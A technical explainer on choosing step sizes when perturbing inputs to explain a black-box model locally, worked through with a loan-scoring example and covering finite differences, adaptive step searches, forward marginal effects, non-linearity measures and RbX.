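# Adaptive step sizes for perturbing inputs when explaining a black-box model locally

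## What a local explanation is and what the step size decides

A local explanation is an account of why a predictive model gave the output it did for one particular input. Suppose a bank uses such a model to score loan applications. The model takes in the numbers on an application form (income, existing debts, years in the current job and so on) and returns an approval score between 0 and 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as an example of a local question. An answer only has to describe what the model does with this application and others close to it, not how it scores applicants in general.

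Many explanation methods treat the model as a black box, a function f that they can query without using its internals. A query is one evaluation of f on one input. The application under discussion is the instance, x0. The method queries the black box on perturbations, which are changed copies of the instance, such as the same applicant with a slightly higher income. It then records the output change, the difference between the output at the perturbation and the output at the instance. Because this requires only queries, it works as well on a vendor's model with hidden internals as on a model the bank trained itself.

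To turn a list of output changes into an explanation, the method has to summarise them in a simple description. The simplest is a slope, such as the increase in score per unit of extra income. When there are several inputs, a common choice is a surrogate, a simple and usually linear model that the method fits to the black box's outputs in a neighbourhood of the instance. If the surrogate has a large negative coefficient on debts, the explanation is that the debts lowered the score. The difference between the black box and the simple description is the approximation error.

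Explaining a model this way requires two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is how far from the instance the perturbations should lie, which is the step size, written h. The second is how to spread a limited number of queries over that range. The step size determines what the explanation describes, while the placement of the queries determines how precisely they estimate it. With only two queries, one at the instance and one a step away, there is almost no choice of placement, so the effect of the step size can be seen on its own.

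### One applicant, five step sizes

Suppose that only income varies and the rest of the form stays as it is. Let x be annual income measured from $40,000 in units of $20,000, and let the black box be

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−8x)).

This is an S-shaped curve. The score is almost flat near 0 for low incomes, climbs steeply around x = 0, where it passes 0.5, and levels off near 1 for high incomes. The applicant earns $30,000, so x0 = −0.5, and the score is 0.018. The derivative is 8f(x)(1 − f(x)), so the true slope at x0 is 0.141. Someone without the formula has to estimate the slope as (f(x0 + h) − f(x0))/h, and the result depends heavily on h.

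| Step size h | Extra income | Score at x0 + h | Output change | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $200 | 0.0195 | 0.0015 | 0.147 |
| 0.1 | $2,000 | 0.0392 | 0.0212 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | 0.5000 | 0.4820 | 0.964 |
| 1 | $20,000 | 0.9820 | 0.9640 | 0.964 |
| 2 | $40,000 | 1.0000 | 0.9820 | 0.491 |

The shortest step gives a slope within 4 per cent of the true one, but it relies on an output change of only 0.0015. If the bank's system reports scores to two decimals, both queries return 0.02 and the measured slope is zero. Random noise in the outputs would cause similar errors. Rounding hardly affects the change of 0.48 produced by a step of 0.5, but the measured slope is nearly seven times the slope at the applicant's own position. This is because a measured slope is the average of all the slopes between the two points, and this one includes half of the climb. At h = 2 the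 average also includes the plateau beyond the climb, so the measured slope drops again. A longer step therefore gives an output change that is easier to measure, but the resulting slope describes a region rather than the applicant's own position.

The entries for h = 0.5 and h = 1 are both 0.964, but the curve is not straight over that range. At h = 0.7 the measured slope is 1.16, and the steepness at x = 0 is 2. The two entries agree only because the curve is symmetric about x = 0 and the instance happens to lie at x = -0.5. Even a careful person who doubled the step from 0.5 to 1 as a check could therefore wrongly conclude that the curve is straight.

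A step can be too short even without rounding or noise. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a method that uses formal verification instead of sampling to prove which inputs suffice to guarantee a prediction while the others move by up to a stated radius. At a radius of 0.01, too few records in the credit datasets CREDIT and FICO had non-trivial explanations to average over, probably because most predictions do not flip within so small a radius.

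When several inputs move together, long steps can also produce records of people who could not exist. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added independent random noise to five numerical entries in census records, scaling the noise to each entry's spread in the data. About 73 per cent of the perturbed records broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative. A high rate is to be expected, because capital gains and capital losses are both zero for most people. Symmetric noise makes each value negative about half the time, so both stay non-negative in only about a quarter of the records.

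### Which question the step belongs to

Every slope in the table is a valid measurement. The true slope of 0.141 describes how the output responds to a slight change in the input, while 0.482 is how much the output changes when the input changes by $10,000. Mistakes arise when someone uses one figure in place of the other.

The more common mistake seems to be reading a derivative as the effect of a one-unit change. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) illustrates it with a curve on which the resulting error is almost as large as the actual change in prediction. The error is worse in the loan example, where extending the slope of 0.141 over one unit, or $20,000, gives a predicted score of 0.159, while the black box returns 0.982. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and apply the slope over a whole unit to a small change. The slope of 0.964 gives a predicted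 gain of 0.0096 from an extra $200, more than six times the real gain. The paper recommends reporting the output change over a finite step, which is exact for any black box, but only for the two endpoints, and somebody still has to choose the step. The software package in *fmeffects* (2023) leaves that choice to the user, on the view that the step should be a meaningful change, such as a particular change in a patient's body weight.

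Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that it is useful to ask how small changes affect a prediction. They accept that a gradient, the set of slopes for all inputs, gives the true rates of change for tiny perturbations, but they find it "oddly artificial" to explain a prediction by comparing an input with an almost identical one. They consider switching a feature off altogether a more natural comparison, although this requires deciding what "off" means, such as what income to assign to an applicant with no income entry. Their argument is persuasive for a rejected applicant, who would not plan their finances around an extra $200. It is less persuasive for an auditor who wants to know whether two nearly identical applicants can receive very different scores, because answering that question requires a short step.

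Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put the dependence on the question into general form. They define an explanation as the simple model g, from a class G, that makes the expected loss

E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)]

as small as possible, where ξ is a random perturbation drawn from a neighbourhood distribution Z and ℓ measures how far g is from f. They show that eight popular methods fit this definition and differ only in Z and ℓ. LIME, which fits a linear surrogate to randomly perturbed inputs, is one of the eight. Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well g fits f over one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least the distance between f and the whole class G. They conclude that looking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile.

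The theorem alone is weaker than that conclusion, because the bad neighbourhood it guarantees may lie far away, where no applicant would ever be. But the table shows that the answers differ even within $2,000 of the instance. The exception is a black box that is itself linear. Its distance from the class of linear models is zero and every step gives the same slope, so the choice of h does not matter.

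Geometry also does not determine which neighbourhood counts as local. Whether $2,000 of income is a longer or shorter step than one more year in the job depends on how one scales the two inputs, and someone has to choose the scales. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore call locality a modelling assumption. They want authors to report it along with their other choices, including the reference input against which a method measures contributions. They use the black box f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the instance (1, 1) to show how much such choices can matter. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a line from a reference input to the instance, splits the credit equally between the two inputs when the reference is (0, 0). It gives all the credit to x2 when the reference is (1, 0), and each result is correct for its own reference.

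### Where to put the queries

Once the range is fixed, the budget begins to matter. In the routine that *LEMON* (2026) describes, N perturbations cost N queries, and that is typical. Even the bare two-point slope needs one query at the instance and one more for each input, so a form with twenty entries takes 21. There are three broad ways to spend such a budget:

- A fixed grid has query points that are evenly spaced or otherwise set in advance.
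- A random design draws its query points from a distribution that ignores the outputs seen so far.
- An adaptive design uses outputs already seen to choose the distance or position of later queries.

Grids and random draws are easy to run and allow all the queries to be sent at once. But fixing the number of points beforehand risks taking too few or too many, as *Sequential adaptive design for emulating costly computer codes* (2022) notes for computationally intensive simulations. The same paper acknowledges that adaptive methods are generally more cumbersome to implement.

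How much adapting the queries helps depends on what one wants to know. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, work out a case where the gain is large. Suppose the applicant asks at what income the score passes 0.5, and we know only that the score rises continuously with income and passes 0.5 somewhere in the range. With n evenly spaced queries, we can at best guarantee an error of no more than 1/(2(n + 1)) of the range. Bisection, which queries the midpoint and then continues in whichever half must contain the crossing, guarantees an error of no more than 1/2^(n+1) of the range. For ten queries between $30,000 and $70,000, the error is at most about $1,800 with even spacing and about $20 with bisection.

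Krieg and Ullrich also state a classical result that limits how much adaptive designs can help. It covers "linear problems", where the quantity sought depends linearly on f and the possible black boxes form a convex and symmetric class, meaning that a weighted average of two members, or the negative of one, is also a member. For these problems, the best adaptive design can at most halve the worst-case error of the best non-adaptive one. Even that gain disappears when the quantity sought is a single number, such as a slope at a point or a coefficient of an ordinary least-squares surrogate over a stated neighbourhood. The conditions are restrictive, though. The result concerns exact outputs and the worst function in the class, and a score known to rise with income does not belong to a symmetric class, since its negative falls with income. Krieg and Ullrich add that where adaptive methods clearly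 do better in practice, the convex and symmetric class was the wrong description of the problem.

Uneven placement can therefore help on a particular curve even when it does not help on the worst one. Caradot, Emonet and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, approximate the area under a curve with N straight segments. The error of a segment grows with the cube of its width and with the curvature there, meaning how fast the slope changes. They cut the range into equal stretches and give each stretch a share of the segments proportional to the square root of its maximum curvature. For the loan curve from x = −0.5 to 1.5, with four stretches and twenty segments, the rule gives about eight segments to each of the two stretches beside x = 0, three to the next and one to the last, while an even grid gives five to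 each. They prove that their bound on the total error is never looser than the grid's, and that it becomes tighter the more the curvature varies.

In their illustration of the rule, they measured curvature at 100 points in every stretch and did not count those measurements, which was fair for their purpose. But someone explaining a black-box loan model has to count them, because they use up the same limited supply of model queries as everything else.

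### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity and stability describe how good the resulting explanation is. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's over a stated set of test points. It does not measure whether the black box is right, so a faithful surrogate of a bad loan model reproduces that model's mistakes. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the random draw or the instance changes slightly.

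Researchers disagree about how to measure fidelity and stability. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity with R², which is 1 for a perfect match, and stability by comparing explanations from repeated random draws for one instance. *ExplainReduce* (2025) measures fidelity with an average loss, where lower is better, and stability by testing each local model on neighbouring instances.

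Fidelity is defined over a stated set of test points, and its measured value can depend heavily on which points are chosen. Burger trained a small neural network on a two-dimensional classification problem and picked 50 instances where its output was close to 0.5. For each he drew 3,000 perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, fitted a logistic surrogate (an S-shaped curve like the loan example, but with two inputs) and tested it on 4,500 fresh draws. The mean squared gap between surrogate and black box was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109, about twice as large, close to the instance the surrogate was meant to explain. This is probably because a normal distribution of that width puts only about 4 per cent of its points within 0.3 of the centre, the radius Burger used for the innermost region. Drawing ten times as many points would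 not change that share, so the surrogate would still mostly fit points farther away.

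## Estimating one slope from two queries

In the loan example, rounding hid the slope when the step was short, and the estimate averaged over the climb when the step was long. The best step is between the two. Taylor's theorem gives a formula for it that depends on how noisy the black box's outputs are and how sharply they curve as the input changes.

### The error of a two-point slope

The forward difference is the slope already used for the applicant, (f(x0 + h) − f(x0))/h. Suppose that the curvature is at most L between the two points, and that every output the system returns lies within e of the true f. By Taylor's theorem,

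f(x0 + h) = f(x0) + h·f′(x0) + (h²/2)·f″(z)

for some z between x0 and x0 + h. Subtracting f(x0) and dividing by h leaves the true slope plus (h/2)·f″(z), so curvature alone causes an error of at most Lh/2. Noise comes on top. At worst, one output is too high by e and the other too low by e, which alters the output change by 2e and the slope by 2e/h. The total error is therefore at most

Lh/2 + 2e/h.

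The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, L/2 − 2e/h², is zero, which gives h = 2√(e/L). The two terms are then equal and the bound is 2√(Le). Because of the square root, making the outputs a hundred times more precise makes the bound only ten times smaller.

The central difference, (f(x0 + h) − f(x0 − h))/(2h), places one query on each side of the instance. The curvature terms are the same on both sides and cancel, leaving an error that depends on the third derivative. If M is the largest size of that derivative over the interval, the total error is at most Mh²/6 + e/h, and this bound is smallest at h³ = 3e/M. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, instead make the two terms equal, with h³ = 6e/M, which raises the bound by only 6 per cent.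 The drawback of the central difference is that it needs nearly twice as many queries when there are many inputs. The form with twenty entries takes 40 queries instead of 21.

If the bank's system again rounds scores to two decimals, e is 0.005. The loan curve has a curvature of 1.09 at the applicant's position and 6.16 where it bends most. Its third derivative is 8.1 at the applicant's position and reaches 64 in size. These figures lead to four different steps:

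| Difference | Derivative used in the formula | Best h | Income change | Error bound | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | at x0 | 0.135 | $2,710 | 0.148 | 0.221 |
| Forward | largest anywhere | 0.057 | $1,140 | 0.351 | 0.175 |
| Central | at x0 | 0.123 | $2,460 | 0.061 | 0.163 |
| Central | largest anywhere | 0.062 | $1,230 | 0.122 | 0.162 |

The true slope is 0.141. The forward difference returns 0 at every step shorter than 0.042 ($840 of income), including h = 0.01. At a step of 0.042, the second score rounds up to 0.03 and the measured slope jumps to 0.24.

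Only the rows that use the largest derivative anywhere are guarantees. In the first row, the curvature rises from 1.09 to 2.8 over the step, so it causes an error of 0.105 instead of the 0.074 that the formula assumes. Rounding happens to cancel part of that error. The guarantee for the forward difference is safe but very loose. It allows an error of up to 0.351, which is too large to tell whether the score rises or falls with income. The guarantee for the central difference is just tight enough to tell.

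The best step thus depends on the curvature, which somebody who can only query the black box does not know, but a rough value is enough. A step twice or half as long as the best one raises the forward bound by 25 per cent, and a tenfold mistake raises it fivefold. A default that ignores noise does not work. Software often uses the square root of machine precision, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which suits functions whose outputs are correct to sixteen digits. Moré and Wild (2010), in *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, tried this default on a program that computes t² by taking thirty square roots and then squaring repeatedly. Accumulated rounding left the outputs reliable to only about six decimals. At t = 2, where the slope is 4, the default step gave a slope of 0, while a well-chosen step could give about four correct digits.

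### Finding the step from queries alone

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, look for a step that balances the two error terms without estimating the curvature first. They compute the ratio

r(h) = |f(x0 + 4h) − 4f(x0 + h) + 3f(x0)| / (8e).

The weights 1, −4 and 3 cancel both the level of the output and its slope. For a smooth f and a short step, the numerator is about 6h² times the curvature. Noise can contribute at most 8e to it, or 1 to the ratio. A ratio below 1 may therefore be nothing but noise, and a high ratio means that curvature dominates and a shorter step would be better. The search goes as follows:

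1. Start with h = (2/√3)·√e, query the black box at x0, x0 + h and x0 + 4h, and compute r.
2. If r is below 1.5, the step is too short, so multiply it by 4. If r is above 6, divide it by 4.
3. Once one step has proved too short and another too long, try the midpoint between them, and keep halving the gap.
4. Stop when r lies between 1.5 and 6, and compute the slope from the outputs at x0 and x0 + h.

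If the curvature is constant, the accepted step is between about 0.4 and 1.5 times the best one. Multiplying h by 4 also saves queries, since the old point x0 + 4h becomes the new x0 + h.

Here is the search for the loan applicant when the form records income in thousands of dollars, so the starting step is $82. The score at the instance is 0.02.

| Step | Score at x0 + h | Score at x0 + 4h | r | Decision |
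|---|---|---|---|---|
| $82 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | lengthen |
| $327 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | lengthen |
| $1,306 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.75 | accept |

After five queries, the measured slope is 0.153 per $20,000, which is 8 per cent too high. This is a good result for outputs with only two decimals.

But the result depends on the starting step. In the original units of $20,000, the search starts at $1,633, accepts that step at once and returns 0.122. In units of $100,000, it starts at $8,165, where the ratio is 5.5, so it accepts that step too and returns a slope of 0.735, five times the true one. The points at x0 + h and x0 + 4h lie on either side of the bend near the top of the curve, so the ratio no longer measures the curvature near the applicant. Shi and colleagues report that a bad start like this rarely caused large errors in their experiments, and that a shorter starting step fixed the problem.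 Starting with a short step seems the obvious precaution, since it takes only a few more queries.

Moré and Wild use the more traditional method of estimating the curvature and putting it into the formula. Their estimate is |f(x0 − h) − 2f(x0) + f(x0 + h)|/h². They look for an h that makes the numerator at least 100 times the noise level, while the outputs on either side differ from f(x0) by no more than 10 per cent. After two failed trials, they still accept the second estimate if it roughly agrees with the first. For our applicant, both trials fail, but the estimates are 1.12 and 1.18, close to the true 1.09. Accepting the second gives a step of 0.083 and a slope of 0.120 after six queries.

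The two procedures give very different results for an applicant on $40,000, at the exact middle of the curve. The curve is symmetric there, so the score rises as much for a step up in income as it falls for an equal step down. Moré and Wild's estimate of the curvature is therefore zero for every h, and the formula gives an infinite step. Shi and colleagues use only points on one side of the instance, so their procedure does detect the bend. Their search starts at $1,633, accepts that step and gives a slope of 1.96, against a true slope of 2.

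Moré and Wild's rule also works poorly when there is a lot of noise. In tests on 116 functions, it could not reliably estimate the curvature for 16, generally the noisiest. On the other 100, its steps usually gave about two more correct digits than steps a hundred times longer or shorter.

These procedures come from numerical optimisation, which uses slopes to find a minimum. Explanation methods such as RbX and *T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) also use finite differences, and T-Explainer includes a search for h. It computes central-difference slopes for all inputs at a trial step, uses them to extrapolate from the perturbation back to the instance, and compares the result with the real output there. If the squared gap is too large, it shortens the step. It also checks for steps so short that the slopes vanish. The shortest step it tries is the smallest distance between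 any two records in the data.

This criterion tests whether the black box is nearly linear over the step. It does not include the noise level, so it does not achieve the balance required by the error formula. T-Explainer is repeatable, however, because it draws nothing at random. Its explanations were identical between runs on the same instance, whereas LIME's changed.

The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Ortigossa and colleagues kept the highest-ranked inputs, set the others to zero and measured how close the prediction stayed to the original, with 1 meaning no change. With three inputs kept, T-Explainer scored 0.96 on a dataset of banknotes and LIME 0.66. On a particle-physics dataset LIME scored higher, for example 0.71 to T-Explainer's 0.63 for a network with three hidden layers. Setting an input to zero is usually a long step, so this test does not measure the effect of small changes,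 which is what short-step slopes estimate. It also compares whole methods, so we cannot tell how much of any difference comes from the search for h.

### Where the noise comes from

Rounding is the easiest kind of noise to handle, because the number of decimals gives e directly. Other deployed models return different outputs for identical inputs. For example, a language model with random decoding draws each word from a probability distribution. In some neural networks, dropout, which randomly switches off units, is left on at prediction time to estimate the model's uncertainty. Moré also lists changes of computer or software library, highly parallel algorithms and variable numerical precision as sources of noise.

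When random noise has no useful upper limit, as is often the case, it makes more sense to minimise the average squared error than the worst case. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, the average squared error of a forward difference is at most L²h²/4 + 2s²/h², and the best step becomes about 1.68√(s/L). Repeating each query and averaging the outputs reduces the noise, but sixteen repetitions only divide s by 4, which halves both the best step and the typical error. Repetition doesn't reduce rounding error, because the same input returns the same rounded score every time.

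When s is unknown, it must also be estimated from queries. *Estimating Computational Noise* (Moré and Wild, 2010) presents an algorithm for this called ECnoise. It queries closely spaced points and takes differences between neighbouring outputs, then differences between those differences, and so on. The smooth part of the function soon contributes almost nothing to these differences, but independent noise remains, so s can be estimated from their size. This takes six to eight evaluations, more than the search for h needed in the loan example.

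Underestimating the noise level e is worse than overestimating it. Shi and colleagues point out that too high a value only tends to make the step too long. If the value is too low, their search may never end, because noise alone can keep the ratio outside the accepted range.

### Many inputs and random directions

Changing one input at a time takes too many queries for an image or a molecule described by thousands of numbers. The usual alternative is to move all inputs at once in q random directions. If there are n inputs and u₁, …, u_q are random directions of length 1, the estimate of the gradient is

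g = (n/(qh)) · Σ [f(x0 + h·u_j) − f(x0)]·u_j.

Each term measures the slope along one direction and assigns it to the inputs in proportion to their components in that direction. A single random direction captures only a small part of the gradient, and the factor n corrects for this. The step size h is often called the smoothing radius because, on average, g equals the gradient of a smoothed black box f_h, whose value at x0 is the mean of f over a ball of radius h around x0 (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*).

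With one input this is easy to check. The only directions are +1 and −1, and averaging their two terms gives (f(x0 + h) − f(x0 − h))/(2h), the central difference. The smoothed function is the mean of f between x0 − h and x0 + h. Its derivative is what enters the window on the right minus what leaves it on the left, divided by the window's width, which is the same expression. The estimate is therefore unbiased for f_h and in general biased for f. For our applicant and h = 0.5, the smoothed slope is 0.50 and the slope of f is 0.141. More random directions bring the estimate closer to 0.50, never to 0.141. (SmoothGrad also averages over perturbed inputs, but it averages gradients taken from inside the model.)

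Choosing the directions at random adds error that a shorter h does not remove. If f is linear near the instance and the outputs are exact, the average squared error of g is (n − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. With twenty inputs and twenty directions, the typical error is 97 per cent of the gradient's length. Twenty forward differences, one for each input, would also use 21 queries and would recover the gradient exactly.

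Berahas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for noisy functions. They find that the number of random directions must grow at least in proportion to n to match the accuracy of finite differences, and they see no advantage in random directions for standard optimisation methods. With twenty inputs, their guarantee requires about 10,900 directions to keep the error below half the gradient's length with 90 per cent probability. That many are sufficient but not always necessary, since the variance formula shows that 760 are enough for a linear f. Both figures are far above the twenty directions that finite differences use.

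One can even leave out the query at the instance and average (n/h)·f(x0 + h·u)·u. Jongeneel, Yue and Kuhn (2022) note in *Small errors in random zeroth-order optimization are imaginary* that the variance of this estimate grows like n²/h² as h shrinks, even when f is constant. With two queries the variance stays bounded, but the two outputs become indistinguishable when the step is very short. Their solution is to query the function at complex numbers, which avoids both problems but doesn't work for a loan form that accepts only real numbers.

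Random directions are easier to defend in a search that takes many steps, where errors partly average out. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) uses them this way to find contrastive explanations, each made up of two altered records. The first is as plain as possible while staying in the same class, and shows which features suffice for the decision. The second differs from the instance as little as possible while falling into another class. For one rejected applicant in a German credit dataset, the second record had more money in the current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. Each search follows estimated gradients for 100 steps, with 50 random directions per step, so it takes roughly 5,000 queries.

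### Decision trees and forests

Everything so far assumes that f has a meaningful slope, which a decision tree lacks. A tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no splits and returns a constant for the branch it reaches. Suppose the bank replaces its smooth model with a tree that returns 0.02 for incomes below $35,000, 0.50 from there to $45,000, and 0.98 above. For the applicant on $30,000, every forward difference with a step shorter than $5,000 gives a slope of 0. At $5,000 the slope is 1.92, and at $10,000 it is 0.96. An applicant on $34,900 who tries a step of $100 gets a slope of 96. At any point away from a split, the estimated slope is 0 once the step is short enough, which doesn't show how income affects the score.

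The smooth model's rounded scores were also piecewise constant, but they approximated a smooth curve with a slope of 0.141, and a good choice of h could give an estimate close to that slope. The tree has no underlying smooth curve, so neither less noise nor a better search will help.

With e = 0.005 and the original starting step, the search of Shi and colleagues never accepts a step. The ratio r is 12 when x0 + 4h lies beyond the first split and 0 when it does not, so it is never between 1.5 and 6, and the search closes in on a step of $1,250, a quarter of the way to the split. Their proof that the search ends requires a continuous function. Stopping the search after a fixed number of rounds gives a slope of 0.

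A random forest averages many trees, so it has more jumps and smaller ones. A short enough step still gives a slope of 0, but a longer one crosses many splits and follows the general trend. The smoothed function is useful here because it can have an informative slope even when f does not. With h = 0.5, or $10,000 either way, the central difference for the $30,000 applicant is 0.48 on the bank's tree and 0.50 on the smooth model. With h = 0.1, it is 0 on the tree and 0.155 on the smooth model. Anyone who reports a slope for a tree or a forest therefore needs to report h with it.

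Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their contrastive method on these models, using decision trees and forests of 100 trees. Their error bound for the gradient estimate assumes a smooth f, and neither model is smooth. The search for a record in another class starts at the instance, where the tree is flat, so it can progress only if the radius is large enough for some perturbations to cross a split. They report the number of directions but not the radius. All the records they returned fell into the intended class, whereas a comparable construction from LIME's coefficients changed the class for only about 10 per cent of the German credit instances with a tree. This is good evidence that the search works, but not that the slopes are accurate, because the method can check the class of every candidate before returning it.

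Ortigossa and colleagues call gradient-based methods inappropriate for trees, because trees have constant values at the ends of their branches. They nevertheless found T-Explainer more stable than LIME on a boosted ensemble of trees with twenty inputs. When they changed the input slightly, the relative change in the explanation was on average 29 times the relative change in the input for T-Explainer, and 144 times for LIME. Stability is weak evidence that the slopes are correct here, since slopes that are wrongly zero at an instance and at all its neighbours are perfectly stable. The paper's tests of faithfulness, which might have exposed such slopes, covered only neural networks.

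## Fixing the input change or fixing the output change: forward marginal effects and RbX

The slope is uninformative for a model like the bank's tree, but we can instead describe a change of a definite size. We can either fix the input change and report how the output changes, or fix the output change and look for the input change that causes it.

### Fixing the input change

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues take the first approach in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*. The user picks a step h, and the method returns the forward marginal effect (FME),

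FME = f(x0 + h) − f(x0).

This is the forward difference without the division by h. For the applicant on $30,000, the FME of a $10,000 raise is 0.482. The calculation takes two queries and involves no random sampling, so it gives the same result every time if the black box is deterministic. The step can also change several inputs at once, such as income and years in the current job. For a categorical input, the step is a switch to another category.

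One argument against derivatives is that people misread them, as described earlier, by extending a slope over a whole unit and getting the wrong output. Scholbeck and colleagues add that although computing a derivative does not require choosing a step, interpreting it does, because an effect is always the effect of a particular change. They also argue that on a tree, a long enough step crosses a split. But the choice of step still matters a great deal. On the bank's tree, a raise of $4,900 has an FME of 0 and a raise of $5,000 has an FME of 0.48, and both figures are exact.

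They consider 1 kg a more natural step for body weight than 1 g, and 5 kg may be better still if smaller changes have little physiological effect. When such knowledge is unavailable, they suggest a step of one unit of the recorded data, one standard deviation or a share of the interquartile range.

A single step size can lead to very different local explanations. In *fmeffects*, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from weather and calendar data, then raised the temperature by 5 °C and left the other inputs alone. The largest effect was on a day with a temperature of 8 °C, for which the forest predicted 2,699 more rentals. The average effect was only 307 more rentals, which described neither the cooler nor the warmer days. On days of up to about 16 °C the forest predicted 728 more rentals on average, and on warmer days 196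 fewer.

### How straight the black box is along the step

An FME describes the two ends of a step and nothing in between. Suppose that ageing a patient by ten years raises the predicted risk of diabetes by 5 per cent. It is tempting to conclude that five years would raise it by 2.5 per cent, but this only follows if the black box is roughly straight along the step. Scholbeck and colleagues measure straightness with the non-linearity measure,

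NLM = 1 − ∫(f − g)² / ∫(f − m)².

Both integrals run along the step. The function g is the straight line that joins the outputs at the two ends, and m is the mean of f along the step. Despite its name, the measure is high when the black box is close to linear. It resembles the R² of a regression, except that g must pass through the outputs at both ends rather than lie wherever it fits best.

A value of 1 means that f and the line coincide. At 0, the line describes f no better than the constant m does, and below 0 it describes f less well than m does. For example, one of the paper's test functions, 5 sin(2x), has an NLM of −0.58 for the step from x = 1 to x = 3. The value is negative because the function falls from 4.5 to −5 and then rises to −1.4, and the line misses this dip.

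For the loan applicant on $30,000, the smooth model gives these values:

| Step h | Extra income | FME | NLM | Line's output change a quarter of the way | Actual output change there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2,000 | 0.021 | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | 0.482 | 0.49 | 0.121 | 0.029 |
| 1 | $20,000 | 0.964 | 0.92 | 0.241 | 0.101 |
| 2 | $40,000 | 0.982 | 0.28 | 0.246 | 0.482 |

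At h = 2 the line rises steadily, while the curve rises mostly in the first half of the step, so the low value correctly indicates a poor fit. The value of 0.92 at h = 1 is much less informative. The curve lies below the line for the first half of the step and above it for the second half, but the value is still high because both gaps are small compared with the total variation of the score, which the formula divides by. An applicant who gets a raise of $5,000, a quarter of the step, gains 0.101, whereas the gain along the line would be 0.241. Checking the halfway point would not reveal this error either, because the curve is symmetric and crosses the line there.

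The measure also need not fall steadily as the step grows. Scholbeck and colleagues propose a "local linear trust region", the set of steps whose NLM is at least some threshold. They use 0.9 but acknowledge that the right threshold is debatable. For the applicant, raises up to about $2,700 pass, as do raises between about $17,000 and $22,000, but those in between fail. The measured slope is between 0.14 and 0.25 in the lower range and about 1 in the upper one. Lengthening the step until the measure drops below the threshold will therefore give a very different explanation from trying a few round figures and keeping the largest that passes.

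Trees cause further difficulties for the NLM. For any raise below $5,000, the bank's tree is constant, so both integrals are zero and the NLM is undefined. For a raise of $6,000, the NLM is −0.4 because the only jump comes near the end of the step. For a raise of $10,000, the same jump is halfway along and the NLM is 0.67, higher than the smooth curve's 0.49, so a model with one abrupt jump can score as more linear than one that bends gradually.

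Computing the integrals also takes extra queries. In their simulations, Scholbeck and colleagues use Simpson's 3/8 rule, a weighted average of the function at equally spaced points. A single application needs four queries, two at the ends and two in between. On the smooth loan model, one application gives 0.89 for h = 1, just under the threshold of 0.9 that the true value passes. For h = 2, it gives −0.19, when the true value is 0.28. Dividing the step into more pieces removes the error but adds queries to an explanation that otherwise needs only two.

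When several inputs change, the NLM only covers the straight path along which they all change in proportion. In the bike example, Löwe and colleagues combined the 5 °C rise with a fall in humidity of 10 percentage points. The average effect was 414 rentals, close to the sum of the two separate averages, 307 and 108. But the average NLM was only 0.36, so 414 is a poor guide to the effect of half of each change. Even if the NLM were 1, 414 could not be used to estimate the effect of a warmer day with unchanged humidity.

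*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) describes a method that instead fixes the required fidelity of the explanation and looks for a region around the instance where the explanation meets it. If the user knows an upper limit on how steep the black box can be, the method can certify part of that region before making any queries. For the loan model that limit is 2 per $20,000, but only someone who had the model's formula would know it.

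### Fixing the output change

*RbX* (region-based explanations; Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) lets the user choose the range of outputs that count as close to the black box's output at the instance. It then looks for the region of inputs where the output stays within that range. If a patient's predicted test result is healthy, the range could be all healthy results. For a yes-or-no decision, it could be all scores on the same side of the cut-off.

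Suppose the bank counts a change of 0.1 in the score as large. With income as the only input, we find how far it must move to change the score by that much. For five applicants on the smooth model, the table compares this rule with the opposite one, which fixes the change in income and measures the change in the score.

| Income | Score | Output change for $5,000 more | Shortest income change that moves the score by 0.1 |
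|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.018 | 0.101 | $4,970 up |
| $35,000 | 0.119 | 0.381 | $1,820 up |
| $40,000 | 0.500 | 0.381 | $1,010 up or down |
| $45,000 | 0.881 | 0.101 | $1,820 down |
| $50,000 | 0.982 | 0.016 | $4,970 down |

In the units of the formula, the step is about 0.25 at x = −0.5 and 0.05 at x = 0. The step is shorter where the black box is steeper, and the steepness doesn't have to be measured first. For the applicant with an income of $30,000, no fall in income can lower the score by 0.1, because the score is only 0.018 to begin with. RbX treats the distance as infinite in such cases.

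The rounding that made short steps unreliable has little effect on this rule. If the bank's system reports two decimals, the applicant's score first exceeds 0.12 when it rounds to 0.13, at a raise of $5,135, so the step is only about 3 per cent too long. The error is small because the chosen output change is ten times the rounding unit. The step gives a poor estimate of the derivative, though, since dividing 0.1 by it yields a slope of 0.40, almost three times the true slope at x0.

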